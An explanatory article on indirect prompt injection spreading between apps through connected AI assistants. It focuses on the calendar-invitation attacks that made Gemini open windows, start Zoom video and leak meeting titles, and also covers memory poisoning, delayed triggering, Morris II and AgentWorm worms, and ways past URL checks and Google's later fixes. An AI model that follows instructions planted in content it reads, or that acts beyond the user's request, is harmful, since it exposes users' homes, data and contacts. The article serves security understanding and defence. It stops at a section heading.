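# How a prompt injection spreads from one app to others through an AI assistant connected to email, phones and smart homes

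## What can a connected assistant reach, and why can text it reads take control of it?

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe a test that they reported to Google in February 2025. They wrote instructions into the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to a Google account. The account's user asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about upcoming events, and Gemini listed them. When the user then typed an ordinary polite reply, Gemini opened a window in the user's apartment. The researchers used only their own accounts, but a stranger who knows someone's email address can also send an invitation. Whether it appears depends on the recipient's calendar settings.

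Such an assistant uses a language model to answer requests and act through connected apps and devices. It reads some *outside content*, which is text, images or audio that someone other than the user can create, such as emails, invitations, shared documents and web pages. An *indirect prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in outside content, that the model follows as if the user had given them. In the window case, the instructions came in through a calendar and caused an action in a smart-home service. When instructions that arrive through one app cause an action in another app or device, this is *cross-application escalation*.

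The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with an older attack on databases (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). At first, the attacker was the user, who typed messages to get a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Indirect prompt injection followed in 2023. In this kind of attack, the user is the victim, and the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly but tampers with something it will read later.

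### One turn of an assistant

A language model on its own produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in conventional software and give it descriptions of *tools*, each of which is a single operation such as reading events, sending an email or switching on a heater. Suppose a user asks what is on this week. A typical assistant then goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software assembles the *context*, meaning all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do next. This includes the company's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new request.
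2. The *orchestrator*, the model that interprets the request and chooses among the tools, produces a short piece of text that names the calendar-reading tool and the dates wanted.
3. Conventional software runs that tool with the access the user has granted, and gets back a list of times, places and titles.
4. The software adds the list to the context.
5. The orchestrator works through the enlarged context and decides again. It may call another tool or answer the user.

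Steps 2 to 5 can repeat many times before the user sees anything. At step 4, the invitation's title, which a stranger wrote, enters the same text as the user's request and the company's rules, and it stays there. If the orchestrator treats the title as a request at step 5, the attacker has in effect chosen the next tool call.

The context also carries over from one turn to the next. An assistant can interpret a follow-up question like "and the day after?" only because the earlier exchange is still in its context, and an injected title stays there too. This is why the window could open one message late. An attack in which injected text takes effect at a later turn is called *delayed triggering*.

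In early 2025, Gemini had some protection against one app setting off another. Its orchestrator (Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, both long superseded) directed specialised agents for the calendar, email, the home and other functions. As Nassi and colleagues describe the design, only the orchestrator could start an agent, and agents did not share their working context. But each agent's output went back to the orchestrator, because a calendar agent that can't report event titles is useless. The injected title reached the orchestrator in that output, and the orchestrator, which was permitted to start the home agent, started it.

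Other companies divide the work differently. Amazon (2025) says that its current assistant, Alexa+, uses "experts", each a bundle of systems, instructions and programming interfaces for one type of task. According to MacRumors, a system orchestrator in Apple's iOS 27 can use an index of data from apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages, and a "toolbox" that identifies which app tools might answer a request. These descriptions suggest the same basic loop, in which the assistant has to read data from the apps before it can choose a useful action.

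### Why the model cannot dependably tell a request from a calendar title

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why text an assistant reads can take control of it. A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and has no separate categories for instructions and data. A developer can put a heading above an email to mark it as untrusted, but the heading is more tokens in the same sequence, and an attacker can write headings too.

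His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. In the prompt, the developer asks whether the CV that follows meets the requirements. If the candidate has hidden a request for approval in the CV, the model receives two requests and has no built-in rule for which to follow.

Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to favour the user's words over anything in a document that looks like a command, marking outside content more distinctly, and running detectors over it. These measures can lower the success rate of attacks. But training only makes a model more likely to favour the user's words, so it still sometimes follows commands in documents, and attackers can search for wording that makes it do so.

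Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases, and the comparison is helpful up to a point. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly built website takes whatever a visitor types into the "name" box and pastes it into a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Brodt and colleagues list the same root cause for both attacks, which is that the system treats data as instructions.

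SQL injection has a reliable fix that prompt injection lacks. A website can use a *parameterised query*, which sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as values for those blanks. The database engine then never interprets the visitor's text as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully close the hole in models that work as present ones do. He also points out that the fix for SQL injection did not protect websites quickly. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010.

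Prompt injection also differs from SQL injection in two ways that matter for connected assistants. First, SQL injection is deterministic, so the same input to the same faulty site has the same effect every time, whereas an injected prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. This is a nuisance for the attacker, but it also means a defender learns little from seeing one attempt fail. Second, SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while Brodt and colleagues find that the reach of a prompt injection depends on the permissions, interfaces and tools of the whole application. An injected prompt can make a chatbot without tools give a bad answer, and if the same model is connected to the heating, the prompt can also make it turn the heating on.

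### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The program makes a request that the outsider could not have made directly.

An assistant fits the description closely because it acts under the user's accounts. In the window case, Google Calendar accepted an invitation, as it is designed to, and the calendar tool returned the title accurately. The orchestrator then treated the title as a request from the user, and the smart-home service carried out the resulting command because the assistant had the user's permission to give it commands. Only the orchestrator made an error, and the home service could not detect it because the command looked exactly like one the user had requested.

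Programmers can usually fix a conventional deputy by making the program check whom it is acting for before it uses its authority. But an assistant's context holds no dependable record of who wrote each line unless developers build a separate system to keep one. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the deputy being fooled. He says an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools.

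That worst case is the *blast radius*, everything one successful injection can read, change or operate before it needs new authorisation. It depends at least as much on what the user has connected as on the model's quality. Someone who has linked an inbox, a phone and motorised blinds can have a much larger blast radius than someone who uses the same assistant only for recipes.

### Jailbreaks, break-ins and plain mistakes

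*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to do something that its training or its maker's instructions tell it to refuse, and the person doing it is often the user. An injection can contain a jailbreak, and Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps of one attack. The jailbreak is often unnecessary, because assistants routinely open windows, delete appointments and forward emails for their users, so the model has no instruction to refuse. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection when the same request would be harmless if it came from the user.

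Ordinary hacking can produce similar results without a language model. A burglar who guesses the password of a smart-home account can open the same window, and the remedy is a better password. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) separates prompt injection from exposed services, weak logins and leaked keys, and also from malicious plug-ins. It adds a category with no attacker, where an agent misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments of its own, but its categories are useful because each problem has a different fix. In practice the problems also make each other worse, because an injection can reach more through a poorly isolated program.

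### What assistants connect to in late 2026

Google publishes the most detail about what its assistant can reach. The Gemini app could already read a user's email and operate a heater when the researchers ran their test, and Google has since added agents that carry out longer jobs. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes one that works across email, files and websites. It warns about prompt injection, giving the example of a hidden instruction that makes the agent take private information from emails and post it on a public website. *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes a version that can link to more than 50 outside apps, including Instacart and OpenTable. Google made it free in six countries on 17 November 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Google's *Gemini for Home* extends the assistant to speakers, cameras and doorbells.

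Apple dates the release of Siri AI to September 2026. In June, Apple (2026) had presented it as an assistant that searches messages, emails, photos and, where developers allow it, other companies' apps. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install and run themselves. Punto Informatico's *Gemini può ordinare la cena al posto nostro su Android*, an Italian news article from February 2026, reports that people use OpenClaw for email, calendars and flight check-in. It also describes an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

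| Assistant | What it can read | What it can do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Gmail, photos, contacts | Create events; call and send messages on Android; open websites and apps; control home devices | Google |
| Gemini Spark | Email, calendar, files and comments in them, websites where the user is signed in | Reply to and forward email; cancel events; delete files; shop and submit web forms | Google |
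| Gemini for Home | Camera and doorbell footage | Operate devices; lock doors; create automations | Google |
| Alexa+ | Connected calendars, forwarded emails, uploaded documents, camera events | Send email; run household routines; order groceries, meals and rides | Amazon |
| Siri AI | Email, photos, notes | Write and send messages; act in Messages, Music and Reminders | Apple |
| ChatGPT's agent | Calendars | Make presentations; run code | Punto Informatico |
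| OpenClaw and similar agents | Web pages, documents, screenshots, local files | Run tools and commands, often with access to files and credentials | Li and colleagues |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the mail, chats and documents that an employee's account can already open, and Anthropic's Claude can connect to a user's Gmail and Google Calendar.

Nearly every entry in the "read" column includes something a stranger can write. The exceptions are partial and sometimes accidental. Amazon says Alexa+ summarizes emails that the user forwards, which would keep a stranger's email out of the assistant's context until someone forwards it. Gemini now turns camera footage into written descriptions, and researchers have hidden working instructions in images given to other models, so a stranger could, at least in principle, give an assistant instructions by showing them to a doorbell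 camera.

The actions in the "do" column also have limits. The assistant asks the user to approve several of them, and some devices are off limits (the Gemini phone app will not unlock a door, for instance). Not every user has every connection. Google says the connections for Tasks are off until the user turns them on, although according to its general help page from June, some apps work with Gemini automatically. On phones, the actions available no longer depend entirely on special links between companies. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini operate apps on the phone to buy groceries, order food and arrange rides.

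Starting an attack also takes less from the user than it did in the 2025 test, when someone had to ask about upcoming events before Gemini would read the poisoned title. One of Google's examples for Tasks is a job that runs every Monday at nine, summarizes the week's email and blocks out time in the calendar. Such a job brings outside content into the assistant's context on a schedule, and the same run can make changes. Google warns that if a scheduled job goes wrong while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop it.

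## By what routes does an injected prompt get from one app to another?

An injected prompt is text with no access of its own. It takes effect only when a model reads it and acts on it with permissions that the user granted for other purposes. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, describes how an agent can use its legitimate capabilities to follow instructions from content that has no authority to give them. An attacker therefore needs a place where strangers can write, a model that reads from it, and an action the same model can take that is useful to the attacker, but doesn't need a bug in any of the apps.

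The injected text also gets harder to recognise as it passes from app to app, as it did between the calendar and the window. Each component can check only the one immediately before it, which is always legitimate.

An injected prompt can do harm by combining connected parts that are each harmless alone. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) studies "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. In one example, a backup skill copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. If a web page gets the agent to run the first skill and then the second, the passwords and keys become public. Among 1,587 public skills, the researchers found two combinations of this kind and built working attacks on both, so the problem was rare in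 that sample. They also point out that a user who approves two skills has not approved every transfer of data between them, and the same applies to connected apps.

Published attacks take six main routes, which differ in the boundary the text crosses and in the component that wrongly trusts it.

### Inside one app, and through the orchestrator to another

The shortest route stays within a single app, where an agent asked only to read data also changes it. In one of the tests by Nassi and colleagues, the user asked Gemini for the week's events, and the calendar agent treated an invitation's title as a request and deleted one of the events. Because only one app is involved, this is not cross-application escalation, and a rule about which agents may start which others does not stop it.

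The second route runs through a shared orchestrator to another app's agent, as when the calendar title opened the window. Here the misplaced trust is the orchestrator's, in what an agent returns to it. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested the same route in a simulated office. Their orchestrator had two agents under it, one that looked things up in a staff database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table with social security numbers, and only privileged users could reach the private one. The attack went as follows:

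1. An attacker without that privilege put instructions into a text field of the public table.
2. A privileged user asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked in.
3. The database agent read the field while looking for the answer, followed the instructions and fetched the private numbers.
4. Its output told the orchestrator to have them emailed to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator passed this on, and the email agent sent the message.

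The access control worked as designed. It checked who was asking for the data, and that person was entitled to it. Keeping the two agents unaware of each other did not protect the data either, because the orchestrator knew about both. Of the five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack.

In some systems, agents message each other directly instead of going through an orchestrator. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one such system, in which every agent receives every message. A web-search agent with no access to the smart lock asked for the front door to be unlocked, and the smart-lock agent unlocked it. In the first version, the search agent was a malicious third-party agent that the user had installed. The attack also worked when the search agent was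 benign but had retrieved a page containing injected instructions. In both versions, the lock agent treated the search agent's request as if it came from the user.

### Out to other programs, and forward to later sessions

Assistants on phones can open links, and a link can start another app. In early 2025, Gemini on Android did this through a "utilities" agent. Nassi and colleagues used the title of a calendar event to make the agent open a meeting link. The phone then started Zoom, which joined the meeting and streamed video from the user's camera. The attack used camera access that the user had given to Zoom, not to any of Gemini's agents. It could get from the assistant to another app because the phone and that app wrongly trust a link opened by the assistant as much as one the user has tapped.

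Links can also carry data out. In another test, Gemini added the titles of the user's meetings to a web address and opened it, and the server at that address recorded them. Google later had Gemini check addresses against a database of unsafe sites. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up by the security company that took part in the calendar study, reports that the check covered only the first address, so Gemini followed a redirect from an approved site and Zoom started again.

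The fourth route is the assistant's memory. Many assistants save facts about the user and load them into new conversations. In early 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a document could write to this memory. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a test in which Rehberger asked Gemini to summarise an uploaded document, then answered a follow-up question that the document had planted in the summary. Gemini saved false facts, including that its user was 102 years old, and relied on them when Rehberger later asked about age. The fault lies in the later session, which treats a saved note as something the user supplied.

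SafeBreach also got Gemini to save a false memory and to create a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. SafeBreach points out that because the memory belongs to the account, a message that reaches someone's phone could affect Gemini on their tablet, computer or smart speaker.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a general pattern of three events. First, an agent saves attacker-influenced text to persistent storage, such as a notes file. Later, the system loads that file into a model's context. The model then does something risky. Days can separate these events, and each is an ordinary, permitted operation. Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading a file can be more dangerous than writing to it, because what an agent reads changes how it decides what to do next. Security engineers usually worry about who can write to a file, since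 writing is what corrupts it, and treat reading as a matter of secrecy.

Zha and Wang found this pattern in three open-source agent systems, which they do not name because the developers were still fixing them. The most useful files for an attacker were the task lists that an agent checks on a schedule. These lists enter the prompt where the user's requests normally go, and models followed text planted there more often than text planted in their standing instructions. Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower" and give no figures.

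### To other people's assistants and other AI systems

An assistant that can send messages can pass an injection to somebody else's assistant. The best-known demonstration is Morris II, a self-copying prompt from 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it spread through an email assistant that automatically stored incoming messages and retrieved old ones when drafting replies. When the assistant retrieved the poisoned message, it copied the instructions into its draft, and the recipient's assistant then stored them too. The receiving assistant wrongly trusts a message because a known contact sent it.

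The researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose email archive is public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The test ran in a controlled copy of an email system, and nobody has reported Morris II spreading through a real one. The private information it leaked went to other people in the chain, not back to the attacker.

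In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on OpenClaw, an agent that people install and run themselves. Their agents shared a simulated group chat, where an infected agent persuaded a newcomer to add instructions to its own configuration file. OpenClaw loads that file at the start of every session, so the newcomer then ran the attacker's command at each restart and spread the infection to others whenever it posted. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the instructions stayed, the command ran and the infection passed on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% across five open-weight models of early 2026. Because the agents ran OpenClaw's unmodified code with its default settings, this is stronger evidence than Morris II about software that people use. However, the chat was artificial and the researchers infected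 the first agent by hand.

In the sixth route, one AI system stores text in a shared document, ticket or database, and another reads it later, without the two exchanging any messages. Brodt and colleagues list a case from August 2025, AgentFlayer, in which a ticket in the project tracker Jira caused the coding assistant Cursor to leak credentials. Naik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant such text by posing as a customer and submitting a complaint, which the company's software files automatically. The second system then trusts text written by an outsider because it comes from the company's own database.

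### Why a rule about one turn does not protect the next

Several of these attacks depended on delayed triggering, which Rehberger had described well before the calendar study. While testing Google Bard (now Gemini) in November 2023, Rehberger found that it would follow instructions in an image to call the tools for flights, hotels and videos, but not the tool that reads the user's email and documents. Google had apparently blocked sensitive tools during any turn in which outside content entered the context.

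Rehberger then sent an email with instructions for Gemini to follow when the user made their next request, whatever it was. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that Gemini summarised the email and called no tools, as the rule required, but that when the user asked something else, it searched the user's documents and printed one in the chat.

The block applied only if outside content had arrived during the current turn. When the user typed again, a new turn began and the block no longer applied, even though the email was still in the context. Rehberger considered the immediate harm small because Gemini then had few ways to send data out, but warned that the harm would grow if Google added tools that could change things. By early 2025 Gemini had such tools, including the one that opened the window.

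Gemini's rule that only the orchestrator could start an agent failed to stop the calendar attack for the same reason. The event title arrived in one turn and the orchestrator itself started the home agent in the next, so the rule was never broken. Brodt and colleagues note that delayed triggering also gets past designs that fix the whole plan before reading any outside content, because the planted text can take effect when the assistant makes its next plan.

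After the calendar study, Google added a defence against delayed triggering, and SafeBreach found that Gemini then refused every plain attempt at it. SafeBreach inferred from further trials that the defence allowed an action if the user's latest reply fitted the assistant's latest question. Its next attack therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the user would not notice or understand, next to a harmless question that the user would answer. SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improved detection had stopped it.

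A more thorough approach would be to keep a record across turns that outside content has come in, but Ji and colleagues show that this can cause false alarms. For example, a user might run a web search and then, in a separate request, ask for a photo, and the system would wrongly connect the two. If the system instead drops the record but keeps the search results in the context, it misses an injected instruction meant to take effect on the second request.

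### A definition of an action too many

In all of these attacks, the assistant does something the user's request did not call for. Ji and colleagues call this *privilege escalation* and define it formally. Let q be the user's request and T_q the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action is either a tool call, including its arguments (details such as a date or a recipient), or a message from one agent to another, including its wording. The system works on q in steps until no agent has anything further to do. An agent commits privilege escalation if, at any step, it takes an action τ ∉ T_q (an action outside the minimal set).

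Take the request "What is on my calendar today?" In an assistant built like the Gemini of early 2025, T_q has two members. The orchestrator asks the calendar agent for today's events, and the calendar agent calls the event-reading tool with today's date. Other things the assistant might do compare with it as follows:

| What the assistant does | In T_q? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reads today's events | Yes | The request needs it |
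| Reads the whole year's events | No | The tool is right but the dates are wrong |
| Deletes an event | No | The request needs no deletion |
| Has the orchestrator message the home agent about a window | No | The message counts, even if the home agent ignores it |
| Adds a stranger's advertisement to its answer | Not covered | The definition applies to tool calls and messages between agents, and not to replies |

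The last row is a real gap, because some of the calendar attacks only changed what Gemini told the user. The definition does handle delayed triggering, because each request has its own T_q. When the user asks about events, reading the calendar is within T_q. When the user then only says something polite, the request needs no action, so T_q is empty and opening a window falls outside it, regardless of which turn the instructions arrived in.

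The definition does not mention an attacker either, so an agent that deletes the wrong file through a misunderstanding also commits privilege escalation. Ji and colleagues exclude such mistakes by assuming that agents overstep only when hostile input leads them to.

T_q is hard to find. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", where an oracle is an imaginary source that always gives the right answer. Anyone can work out T_q for the calendar question, but *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, points out that many requests leave the important decisions open, such as which bill to pay or which message to send. The agent has to make those decisions from what it reads during the task. If someone asks an assistant to pay the plumber's bill, T_q contains a payment to a particular account, and the account number is in an email. If the inbox also contains a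 forged bill, the assistant can't tell from the user's request which one is right.

In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks the assistant to give their daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. The assistant ran on CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the assistant gave the attacker access. The tool calls and their order were correct, but the ID was wrong because the assistant could get it only from the message the attacker had altered.

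A program could work out T_q for every request only if it could tell the user's wishes from a stranger's, which language models cannot do reliably. Practical defences therefore use substitutes for T_q. For example, SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, labels tools and data by origin and sensitivity and blocks suspicious sequences of tool calls.

### Lateral movement, and the comparison with malware

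Brodt and colleagues instead use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking. Ji and colleagues' smart lock example is closer to what Brodt and colleagues call *lateral movement*, the usual security term for an intruder's spread from the first compromised system to others. Brodt and colleagues classify this movement by the boundary crossed. On a single device, an injection can move between agents (cross-agent), as with the calendar title that reached the home agent, or between applications (cross-application), as with the link that started Zoom. It can also leave the device, moving from one person's copy of an application to another person's (cross-client), as with Morris II, or from one AI application to a different one that takes in text the first has stored or published (also cross-application). Movement off the device lets a single successful injection compromise many systems.

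Long-term memory falls under a separate heading, *persistence*, which they divide into two kinds. A poisoned email or invitation takes effect only when a query retrieves it, which may be months later, while a poisoned memory enters every later conversation, whatever the subject. Persistence and movement overlap slightly, because a memory tied to an account can reach the user's other devices.

Both headings come from the study of malware, and Brodt and colleagues argue that injections have become a kind of malware, which they call *promptware*. They arrange its stages in a "kill chain", a term for the steps of an attack that defenders try to interrupt. The seven stages are initial access, jailbreaking, reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, lateral movement and the final harmful act. Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that injections will get in and concentrating on the later stages,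 in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026).

Experiments support this advice. Zha and Wang switched off permissions in one of their three agent systems. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but could not infect others, while one that couldn't write files could pass the infection on but did not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the infection from spreading or persisting, but it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking one stage of an attack can leave another intact. Some of their agents refused to run the attacker's command but still recruited other agents.

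The paper also uses a calculation from epidemiology. If each infected agent meets five others in a round of contacts and infects 84% of them, the rate for the most compliant model, then each infection leads to about 4.2 more. The 84% comes from the paper's trials, but the calculation assumes that every agent meets exactly five others. The 4.2 figure makes growth plausible but is weak evidence of how fast a real outbreak would spread.

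Unlike a conventional worm, which copies itself exactly, a prompt that a model has to rewrite at each step comes out a little different, and usually weaker. When Zhang and colleagues had agents pass the instructions on in their own words, each transfer succeeded 74% of the time, and chains averaged 3.0 transfers out of a possible five. When agents passed on a link to a web page instead, the figures were 86% and 4.1, and with an installable skill they were 96% and 4.8. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the weakening by keeping the instructions in a file and spreading only a pointer to it.

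A scanner that looks for an exact string will also miss a reworded prompt. A model that refuses one attempt may still comply with a later one. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt, and 78% of the time when the attacking agent could try up to three times.

Conventional malware often gets in through a flaw that the software's maker can patch, but promptware may involve no such flaw, because the agent has permission to perform every operation in the attack. Zha and Wang object that ordinary access control cannot distinguish a file the agent saves for its user from one it saves for an attacker. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages of the kill chain, and none of the attacks they reviewed went through all seven.

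The word "worm" is also ambiguous. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) contrasts promptware, in which the model is mainly the medium or the target, with worms in which a model does the attacking and breaks into one computer after another across a network. The difference affects the clean-up. If an injection has only planted text, a virus scan will find nothing, and removing the injection means finding every copy in memories, calendars, task lists and sent messages. But if an injected prompt gets an agent to run a program on the user's machine, it can install ordinary malware, which keeps working after someone deletes the prompt.

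## What did the calendar-invitation experiments on Gemini show?

Nassi and colleagues attacked the public version of Gemini that Google was running in early 2025, whereas Morris II ran in a copy of an email system and the OpenClaw worm ran in a simulated group chat. The researchers used only their own accounts and homes, but any customer could have had the same set-up.

The attacker in the Gemini study has a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and the victim's email address. On the project's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say they wanted to overturn many security professionals' belief that all attacks on AI are impractical. They trace that belief to about a decade of academic research on fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. Those attacks usually assumed inside access to the model, expensive processors and rare expertise.

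### Eleven new tests and three extensions

The study covers three assistants: Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone, and Google Assistant, which also ran on Gemini. The attacker's text could arrive in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. Nassi and colleagues sort what happened next into five classes of threat:

- *Short-term context poisoning* changes what the assistant tells the user during one conversation. It is also the first step of every other attack in the study.
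- *Long-term memory poisoning* saves something false for later conversations.
- *Tool misuse* turns an agent's own tools against the user, as when the calendar agent deletes an event.
- *Automatic agent invocation* starts a different agent from the one that read the text.
- *Automatic app invocation* opens another program on the phone.

Only the last two classes are cross-application escalation. The five classes cover 14 scenarios. The researchers scored each for risk, first for Gemini as they found it and then with the defences they proposed.

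| Scenario | Class | What happened in the test | Risk | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Short-term context | The assistant read out abuse and a false diagnosis | High | Low |
| Spam | Short-term context | The assistant promoted a crowdfunding project | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Short-term context | No separate test | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory | No new test | Low | Very low |
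| Changing the calendar | Tool misuse | Gemini deleted an event at random; in another test it added one | Medium | Very low |
| Opening a window | Agent invocation | The window opened | Critical | Medium |
| Heating water | Agent invocation | The boiler came on | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Agent invocation | The lights came on | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | App invocation | The phone began a download | Medium | Very low |
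| Locating the user | App invocation | A website logged the phone's network address | High | Low |
| Filming the user | App invocation | Zoom joined a call and sent video | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings | App invocation | A server received six meeting titles | Very high | Medium |
| Leaking emails | App invocation | A server received the subject of one email | Critical | Medium |
| Worm | App invocation | No test | Critical | Medium |

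Nassi and colleagues write that they demonstrate all 14 scenarios, but they argue for three of them rather than testing them directly. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's earlier test, in which Gemini saved false facts about its user, and they say they did not repeat it. For phishing, which means luring someone to a fake site to collect passwords or card numbers, they reason from the spam test, in which Gemini showed the user a clickable link of the attacker's choosing. This is a small inference, since only the link's address would have to change. The worm requires a much larger one, because it would have to collect the victim's contacts, send them to the attacker and produce new poisoned emails, each of which would then have to work on somebody else's assistant.

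In its follow-up a year later, SafeBreach reports that the original team could not get Gemini to save anything to long-term memory or schedule a recurring task, although the same method worked on every other tool. The 2025 paper leaves this failure out of its account of the disinformation scenario. SafeBreach suspects that Google had put a stricter check around memory and scheduling than around the other tools.

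The evidence is also thinner for some assistants and entry points than the totals suggest. The paper's summary table lists only one assistant for most scenarios, so the researchers did not show every attack on all three assistants. Most of the tests they describe began with an invitation, but they repeated the Zoom call test with an email and also used an email for the email leak. The table lists a shared document as an entry point for the first four scenarios, but the written accounts of the abuse and spam tests describe an invitation instead.

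The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rates. The researchers' videos show that each tested attack worked at least once, but not whether Gemini followed the planted text nearly every time or once in 50 tries. A burglar interested in one apartment needs an attack that usually works, but a spammer can accept a low success rate because, as the researchers point out, attacking one more person takes only one more invitation. If Gemini had followed one title in a hundred, 10,000 invitations that reached suitable accounts would still have produced about a hundred successes.

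### Getting an invitation in front of Gemini

The attack works only if the invitation is in the calendar when the user asks about events. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, users can set Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those they have answered by email. A known sender is someone in the user's contacts or organisation, or someone the user has dealt with before.

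Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep Google Calendar's default setting for adding invitations, which would help the attacker if that default is "from everyone". Sources disagree about the default. Oliveira (2025), in the Brown University help page *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, gives it as "from everyone". The scheduling company Calendly, in *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* (updated September 2026), says that Google by default automatically adds events only from people the user has interacted with. The default may have changed, or it may vary between accounts.

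The stricter setting would stop a stranger's invitation but not a stranger's email. It also wouldn't stop people the victim knows, who include several of the attackers the researchers consider, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is, a colleague after private data, or a former friend planning a theft. The paper's case is stronger for attackers like these than for anonymous strangers.

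The user then has to act too. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it needs no action from the victim and "one-click" if it needs one. Nassi and colleagues call theirs "1/2-click" because people check their email and meetings several times a day anyway. The label slightly understates what the user must do, since in the smart-home tests the user had to ask about events and then send another reply. The researchers also expect two other versions, which they did not test. The first is a true zero-click attack on assistants that process messages as they arrive, with Apple's automatic notification summaries named as a possible target. The second is an untargeted attack, such as a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name, which could affect anyone who asked Gemini where to eat.

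### From the calendar agent to the boiler

Gemini's design should have made the smart-home attacks difficult, because agents kept their working contexts private and only the orchestrator could start one. In the boiler test, the attack got through this arrangement as follows:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in the title, written to look like a request from the user.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator started the calendar agent, which fetched them, including the planted one.
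3. The calendar agent returned the list to the orchestrator. The rest of its context stayed private, but the title was part of the answer.
4. Gemini told the user about the events and started no other agent. SafeBreach explains that Google's protections at the time prevented an injection from setting off an unrelated agent immediately.
5. The user sent a short, polite reply. The orchestrator read it together with the earlier conversation, treated the instructions in the title as the user's own, and started the Google Home agent.
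6. The Google Home agent had the smart-home service switch on the boiler.

For the window and the lights, the researchers changed only the command at the end. (The prompt that the paper prints for the lights actually names the window, which looks like a copying mistake.)

The attack broke neither of Google's rules for agents, because the rules did not restrict what the orchestrator did with the text it read. The orchestrator was connected to both the calendar agent and the heating agent, so an attacker could use text in a calendar invitation to make it control the heating, without needing a direct route between the two agents.

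This is the study's firmest result, and the missing success rates hardly affect it, because a single success proves that giving agents private contexts and banning them from starting one another is not enough to prevent an attack from escalating across applications.

### From the phone's utilities agent to a browser and a video call

The attacks on other apps began in the same way, with a planted title or subject line and a later reply from the user. This time the orchestrator started the utilities agent, which passed a web address to Android. Android then opened the app that handles that type of address, such as the browser for an ordinary address or Zoom for a meeting address. These attacks worked only on Android, because they depend on the operating system letting an assistant launch other apps.

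When the browser opened a page on the researchers' server, the server logged the phone's network address, which the researchers used to estimate its location. On their scale, this kind of result means a town or neighbourhood rather than a street address. The same visit started a file download, but the paper doesn't report the far more serious outcome of the file opening or running.

The attacker needed two invitations to leak the user's meetings. The first made Gemini include a web address, with the names of the day's events attached, when it answered questions about the calendar. The second made Gemini open that address after the user's next reply. The attacker assembled the stolen data in Gemini's displayed answer, and the data left the phone only when the browser requested the page.

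In the email test, a single message with a planted subject line was enough to send the subject of another email to the server. The researchers call this scenario "exfiltration of a user's emails" and put it in the same top category of harm as stolen passwords. A subject line can contain private information, but the test did not extract the body of any message.

The Zoom test needed the least inference, because live video of the user is the harm itself and not a step towards it.

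### How the researchers scored the risk

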